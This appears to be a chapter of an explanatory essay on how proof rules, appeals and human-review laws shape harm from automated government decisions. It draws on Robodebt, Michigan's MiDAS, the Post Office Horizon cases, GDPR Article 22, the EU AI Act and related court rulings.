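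Better records would help to answer that question, but police do not always log their searches, as CaraComp also reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data protection regulator found similar weaknesses when it audited forces. Compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, and forces needed clearer records and better training. Without a record of the search, someone wrongly treated as a suspect may never learn that a face match was the reason, and a defence lawyer may not be able to prove it.

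## How rules on proof and appeal decide who bears the mistakes

A flag does not harm a claimant until someone acts on it. Suppose a department suspects that it overpaid someone years ago, writes to them and gets no reply. The claimant ends up with a debt if the burden of proof is on them, but not if it is on the department, which still has only a suspicion.

The benefits office in the previous section wrongly flagged 8,400 people at its low threshold and 1,100 at its high one. In this hypothetical case, the office asks everyone it flags for old payslips. Of the people wrongly flagged, 60% send them and clear their names, and 40% cannot or do not reply. If failing to reply creates a debt, the office imposes 3,360 wrongful debts at the low threshold and 440 at the high one. If the office must first prove each debt, failing to reply creates none at either threshold.

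Proving debts also costs the office money. At the low threshold, it also flagged 1,600 people who really had been overpaid. If 40% of them don't reply either, the office has 4,000 unanswered letters, of which only 640 concern real overpayments. It cannot tell which, so it would have to pay for inquiries to employers or banks about all 4,000. If their records settled four in five of the real cases, the office would recover 512 overpayments and give up on 128. In return, it would avoid 3,360 false debts.

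Appeals can undo some of the harm when silence does create a debt. The number of wrongful debts that remain is

W = F × *s* × (1 − *a*)

where F is the number of false flags, *s* is the share of those people who stay silent, and *a* is the share of wrongful debts that people later overturn. If people overturned half of the 3,360, then 1,680 would remain. But someone who has lost the payslips needed to answer the first letter will usually lack them on appeal too.

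### How Robodebt turned silence into debt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, ran it at full scale from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the yearly earnings their employers had reported to the tax office.

A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which a yearly total does not show. Centrelink's staff used to ask the person for these details and, if that failed, get them from the employer or bank, according to Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*. Under Robodebt, if the person did not supply the records, the system assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. For a full year's work, it divided the annual figure by 26, as Whiteford explains in *Debt by design* (2021).

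In an invented example, a woman works for one employer all year and earns $26,000. For 13 fortnights she works full time and earns $1,900 a fortnight. Then she starts a course, cuts her hours and earns $100 a fortnight for the other 13. She reports these earnings correctly and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight during those months. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, so she is entitled to the full $500.

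Her average earnings are 26,000 ÷ 26, or $1,000 a fortnight. A system that uses the average would reduce each payment by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5, or $450. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of $5,850. The tax office's figure and her own reports are both correct, and the whole debt is an error caused by averaging.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Carney (2026) reports in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that fewer than one in ten of the department's clients had steady earnings. Whiteford points out that benefit rules had encouraged part-time work for decades, and such work is often irregular. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, that when he warned about averaging in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

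Because staff no longer collected the records, Centrelink could pursue far more cases. Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that its capacity to raise potential debts grew from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Some people had to find payslips from as far back as 2010. Just over half of the reviews that ended in a debt concerned people who no longer received payments, and many of them had therefore never told Centrelink that they had moved. In the first version of the scheme, Centrelink added a 10% penalty to about 72% of debts, often because the person had not responded.

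### Deanna Amato's tax refund

Deanna Amato found out about her debt when Centrelink took her tax refund of $1,709.87. It had sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). She had no duty to update the address because she had stopped receiving payments. Centrelink claimed about $3,200 for six fortnights in 2012, when she was a student. She had worked full time earlier in that financial year, so averaging her income across the year overstated her earnings in those fortnights almost fourfold.

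After she sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to get her pay records from her employers, and decided that it had overpaid her by $1.48. Its calculations, which her lawyers later obtained, showed that it had underpaid her by just over $480. Centrelink could have made the same inquiry before it took her refund.

In November 2019 the Federal Court, with both sides' agreement, declared the demand for payment invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not support the conclusion that Amato owed the money. Nothing suggested that she had earned the same amount every fortnight, and her own reports suggested otherwise. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful.

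Her lawyers had also argued that Centrelink could not make people disprove their debts. The agreed reasons relied instead on the lack of evidence, but the practical effect is similar, because an unanswered letter is not evidence of what someone earned. No judge had to decide the disputed points after a full hearing, so parties in later cases could still dispute who must prove what.

### Why appeals did not stop the scheme sooner

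Two years earlier, in 2017, Terry Carney, then a part-time member of an official tribunal, had ruled in five cases that Centrelink could not enforce a debt based only on averaging annual income. According to Carney, the department deliberately avoided appealing such rulings to the tribunal's higher level, where the hearings and decisions would have been public. Centrelink continued to average other people's earnings.

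The department also avoided a court ruling in the case of Madeleine Masterton, who sued in February 2019. Within a week, Centrelink had cut her debt from $3,725.04 to $602.87. It later reduced the debt to zero, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Centrelink dropped Amato's debt before her hearing too, but it refused to pay $92 in interest on the money it had taken, so her case continued.

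Very few people reached a court. Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that only 1.1% of debts received a formal internal review, and Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 reached the tribunal. If 1.1% of the invented office's 3,360 wrongful debts went to review and every review succeeded, 3,323 wrongful debts would remain.

Carney counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and puts the cost of correcting them at $2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

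Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The department can no longer keep lower-level rulings against it out of public view, and the new tribunal's leaders must refer systemic problems to ministers or senior officials. Carney welcomes these changes but thinks individual appeals are far too weak a remedy for a mass error. Enough people must still appeal before anyone notices the pattern.

### Payslips that did not show the day

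Amato owed almost nothing, so the right outcome was clear once someone checked her records. It is less clear who should bear the loss when the state probably did overpay someone but nobody can show by how much.

Matthew Chaplin worked casual shifts in a grocery store while receiving a student benefit in 2014 and 2015. He reported his pay after tax, but the rules required him to report it before tax. A tribunal accepted that he had not meant to claim too much. Centrelink learned of the discrepancy from the tax office in 2019.

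By law, income counted in the fortnight when a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Each of Chaplin's payslips covered a week from Monday to Sunday and did not show which days he had worked, while his benefit fortnights ended on a Wednesday. One payslip recorded $473.55 for the week of 4–10 August 2014, but a benefit fortnight ended on 6 August, and nobody could tell how much of the money he had earned by then.

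Centrelink had dealt with such cases through "income apportionment", which spread a person's pay evenly over the days it covered. The practice affected almost three million people and $4.31 billion of debts, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025). The government conceded in 2023 that the practice had been unlawful for years. In the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, ministers said it came from a genuine misreading of the law and had spared people paperwork. They put the median affected debt at $330.

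The department then proposed to use the date of payment whenever it could not establish when someone had earned the money. This reduced Chaplin's debt from $911.98 to $806.16. In 2025 the Full Federal Court, which hears appeals, accepted the method by two votes to one.

The majority, Justices Thawley and Hespe, thought officials first had to ask whether they were satisfied that Chaplin was entitled to what he had received. If officials left out income they knew he had received, they would give him an entitlement "known to be wrong". The judges accepted that lost records might once have shown a greater entitlement. Chaplin's lawyers argued in *Appellant's submissions* (2025) that this approach put the burden of proof on him, since the law creates a debt only if a person "was not entitled" to a payment.

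Justice Kennett, who dissented, thought the law gave one correct answer for each fortnight, and that the loss of a timesheet could not change it. In his view, people who claim a benefit must persuade an official that they qualify, but an official who wants money back needs "a genuine persuasion (based on probative material)" that the state paid too much.

This approach would not have forced the state to write off every uncertain case. Kennett suggested that it could combine neighbouring fortnights and prove a minimum overpayment. Suppose a student's benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $400 a fortnight, and she has $200 of pay from a week that falls across two fortnights:

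- If she certainly earned another $300 in each fortnight, the timing matters. With the whole $200 in one fortnight, she is $100 over the limit there and her benefit falls by $50. With $100 in each, she never exceeds the limit and loses nothing.
- If she certainly earned another $500 in each fortnight, the timing does not matter. However she earned the $200, she is $400 over the two limits in total and her benefit falls by $200.

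Kennett would let the state recover an overpayment based on the $200 reduction, because every possible timing leads to it, but would not let the state assume the $50 reduction. Under the majority's method, the state could count the whole $200 in the fortnight when her employer paid it and recover the $50 even if she had never owed it.

### The High Court's answer

Chaplin lost his final appeal in June 2026, but for a different reason. In the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), all five judges read "first earned, derived or received" to mean the earliest of those events that the official can establish. If the official can establish only when a person received the money, it counts as income in the fortnight they received it. The judges could not accept that parliament wanted officials to ignore income they knew about.

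On this reading, the calculation could be done without the missing timesheets, so the court did not have to decide who bears the loss when evidence is missing. It did say that officials must form a reasonable opinion about the debt and its amount before they send a debt notice, using the available information and a correct understanding of the law. A Robodebt average would still fail that requirement, because an annual total does not show when the person earned or received the money.

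The Department of Social Services' *First Respondent's submissions* (2026) called it "unhelpful" to speak of an onus, or burden of proof, when a tribunal reviews an official decision. This is partly right, because the tribunal makes the decision afresh rather than just choosing between two sides, as a trial court would. But a definition can have much the same effect as a burden of proof. The student in the first example would owe $50 because her timesheet disappeared, even though nobody formally required her to prove anything.

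In *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, written before the High Court ruled, Rudge and O'Donovan (2026) argue that who bears the consequences of missing evidence should depend on who caused the gap. They cite an English case from 1722 in which a goldsmith refused to return the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. The court made assumptions in the boy's favour because the goldsmith had created the uncertainty. Rudge and O'Donovan think the Full Federal Court's majority reversed this principle by favouring the party responsible for the uncertainty. Chaplin had no duty to record his working days, but Centrelink had the power to demand the records at the time and did not use it.

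The department pointed out that it had told Chaplin several times to report his pay before tax, and that it asked him for information the day after the tax office revealed the discrepancy. After an internal review, he waited more than three years before going to the tribunal. These facts weaken the comparison with the boy and the jewel, but they do not explain why nobody checked his earnings for almost four years after the payments ended.

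A time limit would avoid much of this argument about fault. Australia had a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts until 2016. It now has none, although employers must keep pay records for only seven years. The Royal Commission recommended restoring the limit, and Chaplin's lawyers repeated the call in Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026). With such a limit, the state would bear the loss of very old records.

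Parliament has instead protected the old debts. While Chaplin's appeal was pending, it passed an Act that retrospectively validated decisions based on apportionment (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). People with affected debts can apply for payments of up to $600 per debt (Department of Social Services, *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*, 2026). Rudge and O'Donovan consider these payments inadequate for most debts because they reflect average losses rather than what each person lost.

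### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In Michigan, benefit claimants who did not reply to the state's unemployment agency could face a finding of fraud as well as a debt. The agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay. If the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case.

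Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered message shows that someone meant to deceive. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a person accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The agency could collect this from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own and found that 85% were wrong. An earlier review of about 22,000 cases had found that 93% were wrong. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid through an innocent mistake, so not all of them necessarily owed nothing. When staff had played some part in the finding, 44% were wrong.

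The 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit required the agency to review past cases and limited its use of automatic findings. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair procedure. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The ruling gives agencies a financial reason to check before they collect money, which refunds alone do not.

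### South African appeals without new evidence

An appeal helps little if the appeal body can look only at the data behind the refusal. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which began during the pandemic in 2020, pays R370 (about $20) a month to millions of adults with little or no income. The social security agency checks applicants every month against government databases and bank records. Its rules excluded people who received more than R624 in their account in a month.

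Suppose a man's cousin sends him R700 to buy medicine for their grandmother. The bank record is accurate, but the money is not income he can live on. He could appeal a refusal, but the regulations did not let him submit new evidence, such as the pharmacy receipt. The tribunal would check much the same records and probably reach the same result.

The campaign group #PayTheGrants and the Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, challenged the rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held that the limits on appeals were unconstitutional. It also rejected the requirement to apply online and the broad definition of income, and ordered the government to plan for increases in the grant.

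Automated checks have an advantage in a scheme of this size, because officials could not read letters from millions of applicants every month without delaying payments. That argument is weaker for appeals, which involve only people whom the agency has already refused. The government applied for leave to appeal against the ruling. Under South African law, such an application normally suspends the court's order while it is pending, so claimants may win in court and still wait for a usable way to appeal their refusals.

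### When secrecy counts against the employer

Discrimination law sometimes places the burden of proof on the side that knows how a system works. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid workers in the same grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Their union showed that men in the relevant grades earned 6.85% more than women on average, but because employees could not tell how Danfoss had calculated the supplements, no woman could identify the factor that had lowered her pay.

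In *Danfoss* (Case 109/88, decided in 1989), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate if the system was "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman showed that women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. Without this rule, the company's secrecy would have prevented women from enforcing their right to equal pay.

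Later EU laws extended this shift in the burden of proof to other kinds of discrimination, including racial discrimination in social security. A claimant who showed that a secret model flagged her ethnic group far more often than others would have a strong argument that the agency should explain why, and she would not have to identify which input caused the difference.

She would still need the figures for each group, and the agency may be the only body that has them. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what grounds. But a court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as possible evidence of discrimination. The rule also doesn't help someone whose false debt is unrelated to sex, race or another protected characteristic. Most Robodebt claimants would have needed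 a similar rule for debts, requiring the agency to justify its calculation before demanding an answer.

### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission had recommended ending that requirement because it was cumbersome and did little to expose real faults. After the repeal, courts applied an older presumption about mechanical devices to computers.

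The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But a defendant who suspects a software fault first has to find some evidence of it, and the organisation that runs the software usually holds that evidence. This is nearly the reverse of *Danfoss*, where the employer's secrecy helped the employees' case.

The Post Office scandal showed how much harm this can do. The Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches after its accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls in their branch accounts. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, some of which other bodies prosecuted. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in the software could create false shortfalls.

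The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton* (2021). It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. The Post Office had also failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. Proper disclosure would have given many defendants the evidence to rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly, so the presumption was only part of the problem.

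There is a reasonable case for some presumption that computers work correctly, because without one prosecutors might need an engineer to vouch for every phone record and breath test. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform and considered treating complex software differently from simple devices. One option is to require the owners of complex software to disclose known faults and test results before a court relies on it.

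Even a better rule on computer reliability would not have fixed the problem with Robodebt. The software divided people's annual earnings as its designers intended, so a court could have accepted that it was working correctly and still had no evidence of a debt.

### When the state can fairly ask for proof

Claimants often know things that no database records, such as which days they worked, whether someone paid them in cash, and who lives in their home. If an agency asks an employer instead, it may reveal that a worker claims benefits. If the agency always dropped an inquiry when a claimant didn't reply, a dishonest person could keep an overpayment by ignoring its letters. The High Court of Australia made the related point in *Chaplin* that people should not benefit from withholding information they had a duty to provide.

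These are good reasons to ask claimants for facts, and to require an answer while they are receiving payments. At that stage the records are recent and the agency knows where to write. They are weaker reasons when the debt is old, because the person may have moved, the employer may have closed and the payslips may be gone. Silence may still be evidence if the agency knows that the letter arrived and that the person has the document it wants, but Centrelink knew neither in Amato's case.

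The older Australian practice was a sensible compromise. Staff first asked the claimant, who was most likely to know the answer, and then the employer or bank. This was too slow for Centrelink to handle 20,000 cases a week, but much of Robodebt's speed came from leaving out the step that would have shown whether the debts were real.

A legislature can also choose a test that both sides can document. Since December 2020, Australia has based its calculation on when an employer pays someone, not on when they do the work. A payslip or bank statement usually shows the payment date, so the new rule would have avoided most of the dispute in Chaplin's case. A rule based on when wages arrive can still cause injustice, as it did in *Johnson*, where the result was irrational.

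## Laws that require a person in the decision and what that person must know

Someone who finds a missing payslip still needs an official to read it. Several laws now require an official to take part in the decision or to review it afterwards if the person affected asks.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea of requiring a person in the decision to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive extended the rule to other kinds of decision in 1995.

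### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as the refusal of a benefit. An organisation may take such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A government will usually need such a law.

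In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. It also held that a law authorising an exception must require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. The law must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

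Because the judges required all of these together, a government in the EU cannot substitute good test results for a person. But Article 22 doesn't require a person in every decision. A parliament can let a system refuse benefits on its own, as long as a claimant who objects can then reach someone with the power to intervene.

The case arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. When she asked about her credit score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

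If the judges had accepted that argument, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have given her one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

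The same reasoning could apply when officials receive a risk score from another agency or a company. According to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*, Hamburg's data protection regulator said on the day of the judgment that AI systems often prepare decisions in a similar way. The ruling is harder to apply when one department both calculates the score and makes the decision, because that department could explain both.

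The judges also left open how strong the reliance must be. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that they started from the German court's description of the banks' behaviour. In other cases, a high refusal rate would not be enough to prove reliance on a model. If officials refuse 95 of every 100 people a model flags, they may be copying the model, or they may have checked every file and found 95 real frauds. A court would need to know what officials do when the file contradicts the flag.

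### Britain's move from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply to decisions made before that date. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework based on safeguards.

The British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. If a solely automated decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention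 and contest the result.

A person therefore steps in only if somebody asks, which may not happen often, as the small number of Robodebt reviews suggests.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records and biometric data used to identify people. For example, a disability benefit system that relies on medical records can make significant decisions on its own only with the claimant's explicit consent or on a legal basis that also meets a substantial public interest test.

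With parliament's approval, ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. A minister could use this power to demand more of reviewers, or to classify a cursory check as meaningful, which would remove the safeguards from thousands of decisions.

The police have their own version of these rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. They can withhold the safeguards if, for instance, telling a suspect about a decision would harm an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect does not have to ask for this and may not know it is happening.

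### Rules for high-risk systems in Europe and North America

The main test in data protection law is whether a person took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act regulates the system, even if an official makes the final decision. It classes many government uses as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for essential benefits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, explain that the overseer must understand how the system works and where it fails, and be able to override or stop it. Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people by their faces at a distance, two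 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although a country can exempt its police if it considers this requirement disproportionate.

Neither article requires an official to decide each case afresh. A person who supervises a system and can stop it may satisfy Article 14 without reading every file. Kastanas and Pavlidis also see a gap in the Act, because a system outside the high-risk category can do serious harm in a sensitive setting without triggering these duties.

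EU legislators have postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), notes that legislators kept the specific duties on competence and training in Article 26 but relaxed a more general duty on staff knowledge of AI.

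Canada comes closest to requiring a human decision. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places it on one of four impact levels. At the lowest two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. A person must make the final decision at level three, where the effects are hard to reverse, and at level four, where they are irreversible. This requirement is weakened because the department answers the questionnaire itself, which gives it some influence over whether a person must decide.

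In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Federal agencies must train the people who operate such systems, ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer a timely human review to anyone harmed. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum does not bind state governments, so it would not have covered Michigan's unemployment agency.

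| Rule | When it applies | What a person must do | Does it cover assisted decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Take part beforehand, or be available afterwards if an exception applies | Only if the decision draws strongly on an automated score |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Intervene if the person asks | No |
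| UK police rules | Solely automated decision with a significant adverse effect | Intervene if the person asks, or reconsider unasked if police withhold the safeguards | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk system, mostly from December 2027 | Oversee the system, with the power to override it | Yes |
| Canada's directive | Federal system at impact level three or four | Make the final decision | Yes |
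| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal use of high-impact AI | Oversee the system, and review harmful results where appropriate | Yes |

### Why every passenger match needs a human check

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking records to a national unit, which uses software to compare them with databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes that a person must review each match individually by non-automated means.

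A Belgian human rights group challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The judges cited a European Commission document showing that human reviewers had rejected the automated match for at least five in six of the people identified in 2018 and 2019. If the reviewers were right, the system's precision was at most about 17%.

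The judges accepted that these false positives, and possible false negatives, limited the system's suitability for fighting crime. They still considered it suitable because it had helped to identify passengers who posed a real risk. But given the errors, they held that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check.

Suppose the software produces 600 matches, of which 100 are correct, and the reviewers approve all 100. If they also wrongly approve 5% of the 500 false matches, they pass on 125 people, of whom 80% are correct matches. If they wrongly approve half of the false matches, they pass on 350 people, of whom only 29% are correct matches. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the police would mostly be pursuing wrongly matched travellers.

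The court therefore required governments to give reviewers clear and objective criteria for verifying a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment. People affected must also learn enough to decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court. The judges ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had picked someone out.

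The digital rights network EDRi objects to this reasoning in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*. It argues that a system that is wrong about five in six of the people it flags is unsuitable for preventing terrorism, and that the court excused the errors because of the manual review. The objection has some force, since even a perfect reviewer must examine an innocent person's travel records to clear them. But low precision is hard to avoid when very few travellers are terrorists, and the harm is much smaller if a competent reviewer discards the match before anyone acts on it.

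The ruling concerned a directive that already required a person to check each result, and a system that examined everyone on certain flights, so it does not mean that every government algorithm needs such a check. But its reasoning would apply to any government that defends an inaccurate system by pointing to the people who check its results, as the British police do with face matches. Such a government should be able to show that the checks work.

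### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

European regulators said in 2017 that human involvement must not be a "token review". Britain's data protection regulator gives more detail in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says that the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
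- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These conditions apply to every decision. An organisation that spot-checks one case in 20 has meaningful involvement only in that case. Timing also matters. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. This process may satisfy the right to human intervention, but the original decision is still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either.

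However, the guidance excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set. The ICO's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. A department might use this exclusion to argue that a fixed benefit calculation, such as the one in *Johnson*, is not itself a decision and needs no safeguards. Such calculations can still do great harm. The boundary is unclear because the ICO also lists calculating someone's tax bill as a decision with a legal effect.

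The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's data can catch a miscalculation but not a missing fact. In the South African example, the bank record alone did not show that the R700 was for a grandmother's medicine.

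An earlier draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes a remark that court precedents on the subject are scarce. In August 2026, the regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently.

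The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart and refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices but is appealing. According to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says that people are now involved in these decisions.

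Nobody at Uber took part in the decisions, so the regulator did not have to decide how much human involvement would have been enough. It applied the ban to temporary blocks as well as permanent ones, because losing income while unable to work was a significant effect on drivers. A benefits claimant could make a similar argument about a payment that stops while officials investigate a flag.

That argument might apply to the model for Universal Credit advances, because a flag delays the payment before any official looks at the request. The typical delay is short but could seriously affect some claimants. The ICO advises organisations that cannot reliably identify such people to apply the safeguards to everyone.

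The official's part in the refusal is also hard to assess. DWP hides the flag from the official, which is a sensible protection against automation bias. But the ICO wants reviewers to understand the system's outputs and limits, and an official who does not know that a model was involved cannot do so. DWP could reply that the refusal rests on the official's own examination of the claim. That is a good answer only if officials find independent evidence of fraud, rather than assuming that any request sent to them must be suspicious.

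In its *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026), the ICO reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's guidance was still a draft that summer. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said the final version would follow later in the year, before a statutory code of practice.

### The duty to inquire about the system

When a person meaningfully reviews a decision, Britain's Article 22C does not apply and the claimant loses its safeguards. This seems reasonable if the reviewer has already provided the same protections, but none of the ICO's conditions requires the reviewer to tell the claimant about the algorithm or listen to their response. Claimants who face an algorithm-assisted decision must therefore rely mainly on older public law rules.

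The duty to inquire comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which admit pupils of all abilities. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils for them in the little time left before the school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with the comprehensive schools.

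The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the education secretary in 1976. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could choose pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026) applies this duty to assisted decisions. (Aziz Huq, who proposed the right to a well-calibrated machine decision, is a different author.) Samiul Huq argues that if an algorithm materially influences a decision, the public authority must inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. The more heavily officials rely on the system, the more the authority should inquire into it.

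A system can be reliable for one purpose but unsuitable for another. DWP trained its advances model to predict which requests officials would refuse. Even if the model predicted refusals well, it might be a poor guide to whether someone should lose their benefit.

Reliability affects how an official should read the rest of the file. Suppose an official finds a discrepancy in a flagged claim, of a kind that is twice as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, and that the model has not already taken into account. The official can update the probability of fraud with Bayes' rule:

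odds after the discrepancy = odds before it × 2

If 20% of the model's flags are correct, the odds of fraud before accounting for the discrepancy are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The discrepancy doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of 33%, so the claim is still probably honest. If 90% of the flags are correct, the discrepancy doubles the odds from 9 to 18, a probability of about 95%. An official who does not know the model's precision cannot tell which case applies, and may refuse an honest claim even after reading the file carefully.

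The duty is on the public authority, which could test the system once and tell every official the model's precision. Few officials could work it out themselves. The authority would also have to update the figure, because precision changes with the base rate and the threshold.

*Bridges*, the case about police face matching, offers some support for this approach. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. An officer checked each match, but the court held that this was not enough, partly because people also make mistakes when they compare faces. The ruling shows that a human check cannot always replace knowledge of the software, but it rested on the Equality Act, so it does not prove that the duty to inquire requires the same of every system.

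Others link the duty to the data behind government decisions. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils, in *AI in local decision making*, that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where an important input came from or how good it was. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers whether claimants could use the duty to challenge public bodies that fail to collect information about how their policies and systems work overall.

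### How strictly courts should review the inquiry

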